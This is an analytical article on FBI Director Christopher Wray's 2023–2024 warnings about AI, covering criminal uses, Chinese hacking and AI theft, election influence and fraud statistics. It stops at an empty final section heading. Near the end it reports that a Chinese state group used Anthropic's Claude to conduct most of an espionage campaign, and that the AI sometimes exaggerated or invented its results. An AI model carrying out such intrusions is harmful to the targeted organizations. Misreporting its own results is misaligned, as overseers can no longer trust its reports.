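# Christopher Wray's public statements on AI threats as FBI Director

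## Who Wray was and where he spoke about AI

Christopher Wray, an American lawyer, directed the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) from August 2, 2017 to January 19, 2025. In 2023 and 2024 he warned in speeches, interviews and congressional hearings that artificial intelligence (AI) makes criminals and hostile governments, above all China's, more dangerous. He also described how the FBI itself meant to use AI.

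President Donald Trump nominated Wray after firing the previous director, James Comey, and the Senate confirmed him by 92 votes to 5. Wray stayed on under President Joe Biden. After Trump was re-elected and chose Kash Patel to replace him, Wray announced his resignation, and he left seven years into a ten-year term. Before joining the FBI, he had entered government as a federal prosecutor in Georgia, run the Justice Department's Criminal Division from 2003 to 2005, and then spent about eleven years at the law firm King & Spalding. His remarks on AI therefore carry weight because of the information available to the FBI, not because he had technical expertise.

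The FBI does two jobs that many countries give to separate agencies. It is a police force that investigates federal crimes and a domestic counterintelligence agency that looks for foreign spies and covert operations inside the United States and tries to stop them. Wray (2023), in *Statement of Christopher A. Wray*, a text for the House Committee on Homeland Security, called it "a national security and law enforcement organization". Anyone who runs an agency with both jobs will tend to talk about fraudsters and foreign intelligence services in the same speech. Wray also gave a reason for discussing them together, writing in the same text that often no clear line separates government hacking from ordinary cybercrime. Some criminals sell their services to governments, some government hackers moonlight for profit, and governments have taken up criminal tools such as ransomware, which locks a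 victim's files until the victim pays.

A nation-state actor is a hacker or intelligence officer who works for a government or on its behalf. The PRC is the People's Republic of China, and Wray said he meant its government and ruling party, not Chinese people. The FBI uses "foreign malign influence" for covert, coercive or criminal efforts by foreign governments to sway American opinion or policy. Sextortion means extorting a victim by threatening to spread sexual images of them. A force multiplier is anything that lets the same people do more harm or more work, and Wray was describing AI as a force multiplier in most of what he said about it.

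Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or computer code. Like most current AI, it uses machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from a large set of examples, called training data, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Wray told an FBI cyber conference in Atlanta in July 2023 that AI needs "cutting-edge innovation to build models, and lots of data to train them", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. He accused China of stealing both.

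### The main occasions

The table lists his main public statements on AI or on Chinese hacking.

| Date | Forum | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| January 19, 2023 | World Economic Forum, Davos | China's AI program |
| April 27, 2023 | House Appropriations subcommittee | Size of China's hacking force; FBI cyber budget |
| July 2023 | FBI Atlanta Cyber Threat Summit | China's use of AI |
| September 18, 2023 | mWISE security conference, Washington | AI in Chinese hacking; help from companies |
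| October 2023 | Summit of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), California | Chinese theft of technology, and AI |
| January 9, 2024 (aired January 11) | NPR interview on stage at Fordham University, New York | AI in the hands of weaker adversaries; theft of American AI; the FBI's own use |
| January 31, 2024 | House select committee on China | Chinese hacking of critical infrastructure |
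| February 29, 2024 | National security conference, McLean, Virginia | Generative AI and elections |
| March 2024 | Senate Intelligence Committee | Protecting American AI models |
| April 18, 2024 | Vanderbilt University summit | Chinese hacking of critical infrastructure |
| July 24, 2024 | House Judiciary Committee (written statement) | AI in sextortion; Chinese hacking |

According to Fordham Now, the university's news site, NPR host Mary Louise Kelly moderated a conversation on Tuesday, January 9, between Wray and General Paul Nakasone, who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. On January 11, NPR broadcast Wray's answer on AI from that conversation in BTPM NPR's *How the U.S.'s top intel agencies are thinking about AI* (2024). The Record's *FBI Director* covers the same conference appearance, and CNBC (2024) interviewed both men from the conference on January 9. These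 reports all come from that one day in New York, though read separately they could look like a series of warnings over a week.

The March 2024 date for the Senate Intelligence hearing is less certain than the other dates in the table. SC Media's *US at risk of increasingly sophisticated AI tech* covers Wray's testimony that the FBI was working to protect American AI models from adversaries, especially China. The item is undated and refers to upcoming midterm elections, although 2024 was a presidential election year. March 2024 does fit the committee's annual hearing on worldwide threats.

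Wray's emphasis varied with his audience. On a panel at Davos, he told an international audience that he was "deeply concerned" about an AI program "not constrained by the rule of law", according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023). Three months later he asked Congress for money. The Record's *China’s hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff ‘at least 50 to 1’* reports that he gave that ratio in prepared remarks that also requested 192 new cyber positions. He also spoke to security professionals at mWISE, a conference run by Mandiant, a Google-owned firm. There he warned that AI may help Chinese hackers, as Newsio (2023) reported, and urged companies to come forward when hackers break in. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2023), he promised them that the FBI would not turn up "in raid jackets".

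In 2024, Wray again matched his remarks to his audience. At a hearing on January 31 (Newsday, 2024), held by a committee set up to examine China, he talked about Chinese hackers preparing to do physical damage. In McLean a month later, eight months before an election, he singled out generative AI as making foreign interference easier, as the Associated Press reported in PBS's *The U.S. is bracing for complex threats to 2024 elections* (2024). The keynote listed in Vanderbilt University's *FBI Director Christopher Wray gives keynote address at Vanderbilt’s Summit* was for a meeting on modern conflict and emerging threats. This doesn't make the warnings insincere, since officials usually talk about the part of a problem that their listeners can act on, but it does make any single speech a poor guide to how Wray ranked AI among the FBI's concerns.

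### Written statements and spoken remarks

In his testimony to Congress, Wray said far more about AI aloud than in writing. A witness usually files a written statement, then makes opening remarks and answers members' questions at the hearing. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2024) prints the written statement and the oral testimony separately in its record of the hearing of November 15, 2023.

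His fourteen-page written statement for that November hearing does not mention AI, and neither does *Statement of Christopher A. Wray* (Wray, 2023), written for the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on December 5. The closest remarks in the two texts are that organized criminals use "emerging technologies" and that the FBI must keep up with changing technology. Wray (2024) included three sentences on AI in *Statement of Christopher A. Wray*, his sixteen-page statement for the House appropriators' hearing of April 11, 2024. All three concern sextortion, and their point is that offenders can now make explicit images from innocent photographs.

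Wray had used the paragraph around those sentences before. In November and December he cited more than 13,000 reports of financial sextortion, at least 12,600 victims and more than 20 suicides, all for 2022. In April he gave the same totals for October 2021 to March 2023, so at least one of the periods is probably wrong. He also expanded the description of victims to include adults and added the sentences on AI. In his July 24 statement to the House Judiciary Committee, *Statement of Christopher A. Wray* (2024), he kept the AI sentences almost word for word but dropped the totals. Again, he did not mention AI anywhere else in the statement.

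The FBI produced such statements by editing the previous one. The November and December statements are nearly identical, except that the count of cartel investigations along the southern border rises from 78 to 79 and a few dates move forward. An error in the November 15 statement also points to this method. Wray said the Hamas attack on Israel had happened "earlier this month", but it took place on October 7. The phrase would have been correct on October 31, when he appeared before a Senate committee, and by December he had changed it to "early October".

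The October 31 statement was therefore probably the basis for the other two. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing page, *Threats to the Homeland* (2023), confirms that Wray filed testimony. *A Time for Vigilance* (2023), on the conservative news site RedState, lists the testimony's section headings, which match those of the November and December statements in the same order. None of them refers to AI. The October text could still have discussed AI, since the July 2024 statement has no AI heading either and contains the passage on sextortion. But it would be surprising if the FBI had then cut that discussion within two weeks.

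Wray's written statements did not mention AI in late 2023 and gave it three sentences in 2024, but he was already concerned about it before then. He had spoken about China's AI program at Davos in January 2023, and about AI again in Atlanta and at mWISE, all before the November statement. The November and December statements also left out his claim that Chinese hackers outnumber the FBI's cyber staff fifty to one. He had used that ratio before Congress in April 2023 and at mWISE in September, and he repeated it at Fordham in January and in writing in April and July 2024. Its omission does not suggest that he had stopped believing it, and the omission of AI is similarly weak evidence of what he thought, because the statements reused earlier text.

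The statements are better evidence of what Wray wanted from Congress. In November and December 2023, he ended with a long plea to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which was about to expire and allows the government to collect foreigners' communications abroad without individual warrants. In April 2024, he asked appropriators for more money for cyber investigations, counterintelligence and firearms background checks, and warned that the committee's decisions would determine what the FBI could do against Chinese hacking. He did not ask for legislation or funding specifically for AI in any of the four statements.

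In his written statements, Wray's only claim about AI is that it makes one step in sextortion easier. The broader claims from his spoken remarks, about China's AI program, foreign interference in elections and the theft of American models, are missing from all four statements, even though each has pages on China and a passage on foreign influence. The two 2024 statements also have a section on the FBI's own technology, but there Wray discussed the forensic laboratory and its DNA database, not AI, six months after telling the Fordham audience that the FBI was looking for ways to use it. The texts fit two possible explanations. The FBI may have been more willing to endorse a claim about a crime it was already investigating than a forecast. More simply, it could be that the sextortion paragraph happened to get an update and the China section did not.

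Spoken remarks have the opposite weakness. Kelly asked Wray directly how AI complicated his mission. The Record reported that he and Nakasone talked about AI at length in New York, but a moderator had put it on the agenda. AI was "front of mind" at the time, as Kelly said in introducing the segment. How often AI comes up in his interviews therefore partly reflects his interviewers' interest. Wray was also less precise on stage than on paper. At Fordham he said that AI takes "JV" adversaries and makes them "varsity", terms from American school sports for the second team and the first. He gave no figures and named no case, so the claim is much harder to test than the three sentences on sextortion.

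## AI as a force multiplier for criminals and hostile states

Wray's broadest claim about AI was that it makes attackers more capable. In Atlanta in July 2023, he said the FBI assessed that AI would soon make attackers' capabilities more powerful, sophisticated, customizable and scalable. He used the same four adjectives at the mWISE conference that September, according to VOA's *FBI Echoes Warning on Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, and added, without giving specifics, that criminals and hostile governments were "already exploiting that technology".

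The claim can mean at least three things. AI might let unskilled people do what once took skill. It might let skilled people work faster and against more targets. Or it might enable attacks that nobody could carry out before. These call for different responses. If AI mainly helps novices, the police should expect more offenders, and if it mainly speeds up experts, defenders have less time to react. Defenders would need entirely new defenses only if AI enabled new kinds of attack.

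Wray came closest to separating these readings in McLean in February 2024. According to Defense One's *FBI* (2024), he said AI was turning "mediocre bad guys" into intermediate ones, while more sophisticated hackers were using it "to increase the speed and scale of their efforts". The most expert adversaries, he said, would "very soon" find ways to use it "to be even more elite". He was therefore saying that AI already helped the first two groups, and predicting that it would help the third. That prediction does not amount to a forecast of new kinds of attack, since a more elite hacker may only do familiar things better.

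He made that forecast repeatedly without giving a date. In October 2023 he expected the change "in fairly short order". In January 2024 he said the day when AI would help "black belt adversaries" was "coming fast", according to the NPR transcript published by WCBE (2024). In August 2024 his chief of staff, Jonathan Lenzner, said the FBI was still "bracing for" it, according to a podcast transcript from Washington AI Network (2024). Wray never said what would count as the forecast coming true, so it is harder to check than his claims about the present.

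### Wray's examples of misuse

Wray gave his fullest list of examples on October 17, 2023, at the Five Eyes summit hosted by the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. He called AI "an amplifier for all sorts of misconduct" (Hoover Institution, 2023, transcript). He said people could use it to find software flaws, write code that exploits them, and improve spear phishing, the sending of deceptive messages tailored to a particular person. His last example was virtual kidnapping, a scam in which a caller falsely claims to be holding someone's child and can now use AI to imitate the child's voice. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, spoke next and said he was reluctant to "give good ideas to bad people", which may be one reason officials' public examples contain so little detail.

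Finding flaws and writing code could support either of the first two readings, because AI gives novices a new ability and saves experts time. Wray did not say which he had in mind. Phishing fits the claim about novices better. Bryan Vorndran, who ran the FBI's Cyber Division, told Washington AI Network that a criminal who does not understand English can now produce a well-written message. Wray also said Chinese hackers actively use spear phishing. A large state program can presumably find people who write good English, so AI would mostly help it send more messages.

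Virtual kidnapping with a cloned voice is closer to a new crime, because an ordinary caller could not previously reproduce a particular child's voice. Vorndran said four or five seconds of recorded speech are enough to clone a voice. But the scam is older than AI, and his advice to parents, to hang up and call the child, would also have worked against the earlier version.

In October Wray had mostly described what people could do with AI, but by January 2024 he was describing uses the FBI had seen. He still gave no numbers, but The Record reported him saying that hackers had used AI to write more convincing phishing emails, and that agents had come across it in virtual kidnappings and among people trying to hide searches for bomb-making instructions. That last example doesn't fit any of the three readings well, because hiding a search makes someone harder to notice without making them more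 skilled.

### Sextortion

Sextortion is the one example Wray explained step by step in writing. In *Oversight of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, Wray (2024) wrote that the hardest part of the crime is persuading a child to share a first explicit image. AI removes that step, because the offender can fabricate an image from ordinary photographs and use it to demand money or real images. Wray added that many financially motivated schemes originate in West Africa, particularly Nigeria and Ivory Coast.

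This supports the claim about novices, since the offender no longer needs to be good at winning a child's trust. It also supports the claim about scale, since Vorndran said criminals can skip the grooming phase, which takes time, and a child who would never have sent an image can now become a victim. The crime is the same, though, and the offender still has to frighten the victim into complying. Neither man said how many cases involved fabricated images.

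The same statement includes an older argument about cybercrime that does not involve AI. Wray wrote that individual hackers had not necessarily become much more sophisticated, but they could "more easily rent sophisticated capabilities". Criminals were already selling ready-made ransomware and stolen passwords to people who could not have produced them. The mechanism is the same as in his claim about novices, so AI's contribution is what it adds to this existing market. That may be fairly little for ransomware but is probably more for sextortion, because AI removes the need for criminals to persuade victims themselves, and persuasion is harder to rent.

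One weakness of rented tools is that police can target the seller. In April 2023 the FBI and its partners seized 11 internet domains belonging to Genesis Market, which sold access to data from more than 1.5 million compromised computers. AI may lack this weakness, because someone who runs a model on their own machine doesn't depend on such a seller.

### Foreign influence and the 2024 election

Wray applied the same claim to elections, saying in McLean that generative AI was "lowering the barrier to entry" for foreign influence by more and less sophisticated governments alike, and making influence operations more realistic and harder to detect. He did not claim that these operations would change election results. In January he had told his New York audience that more countries were trying to influence American elections, but that the defenses had also improved. The Record reported that he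 said none of the interference in recent election cycles had put the vote count at risk "in any material way".

Larissa Knapp, an FBI executive assistant director, made the claim in writing to the Senate Intelligence Committee that May. In *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections*, Knapp (2024) wrote that generative AI had made fake accounts and media easier to create, made weaker adversaries more capable, and given stronger ones more "scale and efficiency". She did not mention new kinds of operation. Wray's own statement two months later left the claim out. Since the FBI had already made it formally to Congress, the omission more likely came from reusing old text than from caution.

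Before the 2024 election, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) found that AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionized them. An official told reporters that AI was "a malign influence accelerant, not yet a revolutionary influence tool", according to Connecticut Public (2024). Russia had produced the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video. Iran had used AI to help write social media posts and fake news articles. China, the country Wray worried about most, was using AI to inflame American disputes but not in any operation aimed at the election's outcome.

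That supports Wray on speed and scale. It also suggests why the effect was limited. ODNI wrote that the risk depended on whether foreign governments could get around the restrictions in AI tools or build their own models, avoid detection, and get the material to the right audience. AI had made the material easier to produce but had not made it easier to find an audience. Some fakes did not need AI. The agencies judged that Russian operatives had staged a video in which a woman falsely accused Vice President Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. The clearest case of AI helping someone without special resources came from the United States. PBS reported on the day of Wray's McLean speech that a political consultant had admitted paying a New Orleans street magician to make a robocall in President Biden's voice.

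ODNI noted that even Russia's AI content varied in how far it had been released and spread online. Vorndran told Washington AI Network that one Russian operation used AI to build a network of fake accounts on X, which spread narratives favorable to Russia. He did not say how many people the accounts had reached.

### Fraud complaints

The best figures on AI and ordinary crime come from victims' complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Its report on 2025 was the first in 25 years to have a section on AI, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). PPC Land reports that 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints (about 2%) referred to AI, and that these accounted for more than $893 million of the $20.877 billion in losses (about 4%).

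Those shares are modest. Total losses rose 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion, and AI-linked losses would account for only about a fifth of that increase even if they were all new that year. The average AI-linked complaint involved about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. AI may make fraud more effective, but the mix of crimes is a more likely explanation. Investment scams, which tend to involve large losses even without AI, made up $632 million of the AI-linked losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. They also accounted for $8.6 billion of losses overall.

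It isn't clear how well the label captures AI use. IC3 adds "AI Related" to another crime type to describe the tool behind the crime, and uses it only for tracking. The count relies on what victims report. A victim who never realizes that a voice was cloned won't mention AI, and the FBI says the figures may be too low. The count could also be too high if victims wrongly suspect AI or a fraudster merely advertised an "AI" investment. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact total, but it does show that criminals were using AI against ordinary people at some scale, which Wray had asserted in 2023 without evidence. It can't show growth, because there is no earlier year to compare, and it doesn't show whether the offenders were novices or professionals.

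### Hacking and the flood of software flaws

In September 2026 FBI officials were still making Wray's argument. Jason Bilnoski, a deputy assistant director in the Cyber Division, said in CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* that AI is "taking actors to the next level". He described an exponential increase in its use by criminals and governments and said that "the wave is coming". But he also said that basic measures, such as requiring more than a password to log in, would still prevent the attacks that the FBI investigates, including those involving AI, and he expected this to hold for the next 18 months. This counts against the idea that AI had already brought wholly new attacks, because the FBI should then have noticed the old defenses failing.

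One of Wray's examples at Stanford, finding software flaws, can be tested more directly. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that by November 13, 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year in the main public catalogue, compared with another tracker's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI-assisted searches, but the share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

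Sceptics take this as a sign that more attempts or opportunities need not bring proportionally more harm. An attacker who already has one working way into a network gains little from a second, and still has to turn the access into money or intelligence. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that in the first half of the year the number of published flaws grew 45% over the previous six months, while the number newly known to be exploited grew only 10%, to 495. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. The firm concluded that AI's impact so far was "real but modest" and that the warnings had been overhyped.

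There are good replies to this. People who publish flaws are mostly trying to get them fixed, and attackers have no reason to publish theirs, so the surge reflects defenders' use of AI more than attackers'. Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays steady, the number rises with the total, and 1.4% of 100,222 would be about 1,400 exploited flaws. Exploitation often comes months or years after publication, as VulnCheck acknowledged, so many of the 2026 flaws have not had time to be counted. Attackers are also getting faster, with the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

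Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. The group counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. That is a rise of about two-thirds in the monthly rate, compared with VulnCheck's 10%. Google's totals are also much smaller than VulnCheck's, so the two evidently count different things, and the gap between their results is a reason not to rely on either alone.

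Google attributed the increase to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that were already public, rather than to a rise in unknown ones. Its researchers thought attackers might be using AI to compare software before and after a fix, which reveals the flaw, and then attacking those who had not yet installed the fix. Skilled hackers did this long before AI, so the finding fits Wray's claim about speed much better than his forecast of a more elite adversary. It also explains how Bilnoski could recommend the old defenses while his colleague Colleen Ferranti told the same conference that organizations now have to install fixes continuously rather than every quarter.

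## China's hacking, stolen data and AI ambitions

Wray went beyond his general claim that AI makes attackers more capable and described a self-reinforcing cycle in China. He said China runs the world's largest hacking program and has stolen vast amounts of personal data and commercial technology. In his account, China uses the stolen material to build AI, unconstrained by the rule of law, and then uses that AI to hack more effectively and steal more. If every step is true, China's advantage will keep growing, which is much more alarming than Chinese hackers merely gaining a useful tool.

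At Davos in January 2023, Wray said China was building its AI program on "massive troves" of stolen technology and sensitive data (Tucker, 2023, *FBI chief is 'deeply concerned' by China's A.I. program*). He feared that China would use AI for more hacking, more theft and the repression of dissidents at home and abroad. In Atlanta that July, he said China could now "close the cycle" by using what its hackers had stolen to power even stronger hacking with AI.

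Wray gave the best-known version of this warning at the Senate Intelligence Committee's hearing on worldwide threats on March 11, 2024, according to the official transcript, Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2025). Senator Mike Rounds asked whether China and Russia might use AI to develop biological weapons. Wray left the military side to others and talked about the need to protect American AI from theft, partly because better AI is one of the best defenses against AI. If China stole American AI to power its hacking program, he said, "it makes words like 'force multiplier' sound like an understatement".

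At Davos, Wray had worried about the theft of personal data and intellectual property in general, but by the time he spoke in the Senate he was worried about the theft of AI itself. A thief who takes a finished model doesn't have to turn stolen records into a working one, so the Senate warning avoided the hardest step of the argument. It was also conditional, since Wray did not tell the senators that China had stolen an American model.

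### The size of the hacking program

Wray usually made two claims together about the scale of China's hacking. In the Fordham conversation broadcast by BTPM NPR, he said China had a bigger hacking program than every other major nation combined. He then said that if all the FBI's cyber staff worked only on China, Chinese hackers would still outnumber them 50 to 1.

Wray did not define "bigger". He could have meant people, money or successful break-ins, and each might produce a different ranking. Taken literally, "every other major nation" includes the United States, which keeps much of its own hacking capacity secret. Semafor noted that an early 2023 report by American intelligence agencies called China the "broadest, most active, and persistent" cyber espionage threat. That ranks China first, but it does not establish that China's hacking program is bigger than all the others combined.

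Wray published neither of the numbers behind the ratio, so although it sounds more precise, a listener who doesn't know how many cyber staff the FBI has can learn very little from it about how many hackers China has. His April 2024 statement to House appropriators, *Federal Bureau of Investigation Budget Request for Fiscal Year 2025* (Wray, 2024), gave the FBI's total requested workforce as 37,083 positions but did not specify how many worked on cyber. If the FBI had 1,000 cyber agents and analysts, for example, the ratio would imply at least 50,000 Chinese hackers, or at least 100,000 if the FBI had 2,000.

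It is also unclear whom Wray counted as a hacker. A hacking operation needs programmers, translators, analysts and managers as well as the people who break into networks. On NPR he called the ratio "probably a conservative estimate" because China also hires criminals, which suggests that he had left them out. On the American side he counted only the FBI, leaving out the National Security Agency, Cyber Command, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies and other agencies defend their networks. Adding only Cyber Command's main force of about 6,000 people to the 1,000 FBI staff in the illustration would cut the ratio from 50 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

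Nakasone, who led the first two of those agencies, was sitting next to Wray when Wray gave the figure at Fordham. Nakasone agreed that the United States would never match China's numbers, but said "the soundbite shouldn't be 50 to 1" and that people should ask about the quality of each side's hackers and partnerships. He had a good point, because one operation by a fairly small team can undo the work of many hackers, though the hackers can start again. In January 2024, for example, the FBI announced that it had used a court order to shut down a network of hundreds of hijacked routers. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had been using them to hide its preparations for attacks on American communications, energy, transport and water systems.

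### The ratio as a budget argument

Wray used the ratio when he asked Congress for money. For fiscal 2024, the FBI requested $63.4 million and 192 more cyber positions. The Record reported that these comprised 31 special agents, 8 intelligence analysts and 153 professional staff. For fiscal 2025, after Congress cut the FBI's funding, Wray asked for only $7.0 million and 12 cyber positions, 4 of them for agents and none for analysts. He asked separately for $17.8 million and 44 positions to counter foreign intelligence services.

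Neither request would have changed the ratio much. In the same illustration, the 39 agents and analysts requested for 2024 would have lowered it from 50 to 1 to about 48 to 1, and the four agents requested for 2025 would have lowered it to 49.8 to 1. Even counting all 192 positions in the first request, the ratio would have been about 42 to 1. Wray warned the appropriators that their decision would matter more as 2027 approached, the year he said China's Communist Party had targeted for a possible invasion of Taiwan. But the request shrank by almost 90% in a year while the ratio stayed the same, so the ratio can't have determined how much he asked for, and he used it instead to convey how badly outnumbered the FBI felt.

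There is still a reasonable case for believing him. Estimates of a foreign hacking force depend on intercepted messages and human sources, and publishing the calculation could show China what the United States knows. Members of the intelligence committees can ask for the classified basis in closed session, and a director who knowingly gave Congress a false figure would risk his job and possibly prosecution. Nakasone, who was probably better placed than anyone to know if the number was wildly wrong, objected to its relevance but did not dispute it.

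The FBI's record with such figures is a reason for caution, though. In 2018 it admitted overcounting the locked phones its investigators could not open. Wray had cited nearly 7,800 for the previous year while arguing that encryption was obstructing the police. The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, and the FBI blamed programming errors. The error doesn't show bad faith, but hackers in China are much harder to count than phones in the FBI's own custody. It seems safest to accept that China's hacking force is very large and to treat 50 to 1 as an estimate that outsiders cannot check.

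### What China has stolen

The evidence that China steals on a large scale is much stronger than the evidence for the ratio. In 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of China's military with breaking into the credit agency Equifax and taking the personal data of about 145 million Americans. Wray told NPR that Chinese thieves had targeted companies in biotechnology, aviation, AI, health care and agriculture, from the largest corporations to small startups. Many of the thieves did not need to hack, and Wray's April 2024 statement also listed corrupt employees, joint ventures and pressure on American companies operating in China as methods.

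Some of his other figures measure the FBI's activity more than China's, since an agency that puts more people on a problem will open more cases even if the problem has not grown. He said that investigations related to the Chinese government had risen by about 1,300%, over a period he could not recall, and that the FBI had at one point been opening a new one every 12 hours.

China rejects all of this. Its embassy in Washington did not immediately answer questions about the Davos remarks, but Tucker noted that Beijing has repeatedly accused Washington of fearmongering. China's government says it opposes hacking and that the United States is the worse offender, and in 2024 one of its cybersecurity agencies claimed that American agencies had invented the story of Volt Typhoon. These general denials are weak evidence against detailed indictments. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025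 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the infrastructure hacking to American officials at a meeting in Geneva. That makes Wray's account of the hacking more believable, but it doesn't support any particular number.

Wray did not extend his accusations to Chinese people. He told NPR that Chinese Americans were often victims of China's government, and he said at the Senate hearing that some Chinese migrants crossing the southern border were fleeing the Chinese Communist Party and shared American concerns about it. That distinction between the government and people of Chinese origin is harder to maintain in investigations. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a program to counter Chinese espionage, after complaints that it had cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin.

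### Whether stolen data helps to build AI

Using stolen data to make AI better at hacking is the weakest step in the loop. A model learns to hack mainly from computer code, technical writing about software flaws, and practice on tasks where a computer can check the result. Names, birth dates and Social Security numbers don't help with that. Stolen source code and engineering documents would be more useful, but developers already have enormous amounts of public code, so it is hard to say how much the stolen material adds.

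An intelligence service could also use AI to search stolen records for officials with large debts, or to write better spear-phishing emails. AI would then make old thefts more valuable and help hackers choose their next victims. But the service could do this with a model that had never trained on the stolen data, so this use doesn't support Wray's claim that the thefts were a foundation of China's AI program.

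Stolen technology is a more plausible foundation, and the best-documented example involves Google. In the week before the March 2024 hearing, federal agents arrested Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google software engineer. CyberScoop's *Intelligence officials warn pace of innovation in AI threatens US* (2024) mentioned the arrest next to Wray's warning, but Wray did not mention it in his answer to Rounds.

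According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets. They accused him of copying more than 500 confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese companies, one of which he had founded. Wray said the case showed how far "affiliates of companies" based in China would go to steal American innovation, but he did not say that Ding had worked for China's government.

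In February 2025, a month after Wray left office, prosecutors expanded the charges to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. A jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts in January 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, jurors heard that he had applied to a government talent program in Shanghai and had said he would help China reach international standards in computing power. An FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government".

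On August 20, 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria called it "the rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). He let the theft convictions stand. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

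Ding is appealing, but in October 2026 the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports that the sanctions cover five Chinese entities. The department did not have to persuade a jury, so the sanctions are weak evidence that Ding was working for the state.

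The case supports Wray's narrower claim that people with ties to Chinese companies steal valuable American AI technology. Ding took designs for Google's chips and networking equipment, and for the software that links thousands of chips to train large models. These would be very useful to a developer short of computing power. But Ding was an employee who copied files he had permission to see, so no hacking was involved, and he took neither a finished model nor training data. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concluded that the government had "proved a theft and did not prove a state", so the case lacks proof of the state involvement that Wray's loop requires in addition to theft.

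### The rule of law

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to train their models on data from lawful sources, so Wray's phrase "not constrained by the rule of law" makes more sense as a claim that Chinese companies cannot refuse the Chinese Communist Party. At the March 2024 hearing, Senator Marco Rubio told him that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok's algorithm, would have to hand over data or change what Americans saw if the party demanded it, and could not fight the demand in court. Wray said that this was his understanding too. By the same reasoning, a Chinese AI company could not refuse to help state hackers.

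At Davos, Wray said he always had the same two reactions to AI, first amazement that "we" could do something and then alarm that "they" could. Unlike American companies, which can and do take their government to court, Chinese companies have no independent courts to turn to. This gives China's government easier access to their models and data. It matters less for hacking foreigners, which American agencies also do, with legal approval, and it doesn't make stolen data such as credit files more useful for training models.

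### Chinese models and state hacking since 2025

Chinese developers have become much stronger since Wray made these remarks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as one OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. It was open-weight, so anyone could download it and run it on their own machines. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months.

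State hackers in China can already use a good domestic model in private, so stealing an American model would gain them only the difference between the two. A lead of a few months could still matter, because AI's hacking abilities are improving quickly and American companies hold back some of their strongest models. Wray's "understatement" was easier to defend in March 2024, when China's alternatives were weaker.

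China's own share of this progress is disputed. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. This technique, called distillation, involves sending a model many questions and training another model on the answers. The White House has since accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, The Next Web reported. If the accusations are right, American innovation is helping to build Chinese AI, as Wray said, and far more directly than stolen personal data could. But a developer can distill a model through ordinary accounts, without hacking. American companies forbid distillation in their terms of service, and whether the law treats it as theft is unsettled.

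State hackers can also use American models through accounts. Nakasone told the Fordham audience in January 2024 that America's adversaries were "all using U.S. AI models", which he saw as a reason to protect the models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model, Claude, in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations and had broken into a small number of them. The AI carried out most of the campaign and people stepped in at the main decisions, though the AI sometimes exaggerated or invented its results.

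That case strongly supports Wray's view that AI would make capable state hackers faster. It only weakly supports the loop, because the group got access to the model without stealing it, and Anthropic did not suggest that stolen data had helped build the model. Anthropic could detect the campaign and close the accounts because the hackers were using its computers. Theft would be worse, because the company could have done neither if they had stolen the model and run it in China.

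## The FBI's own use of AI

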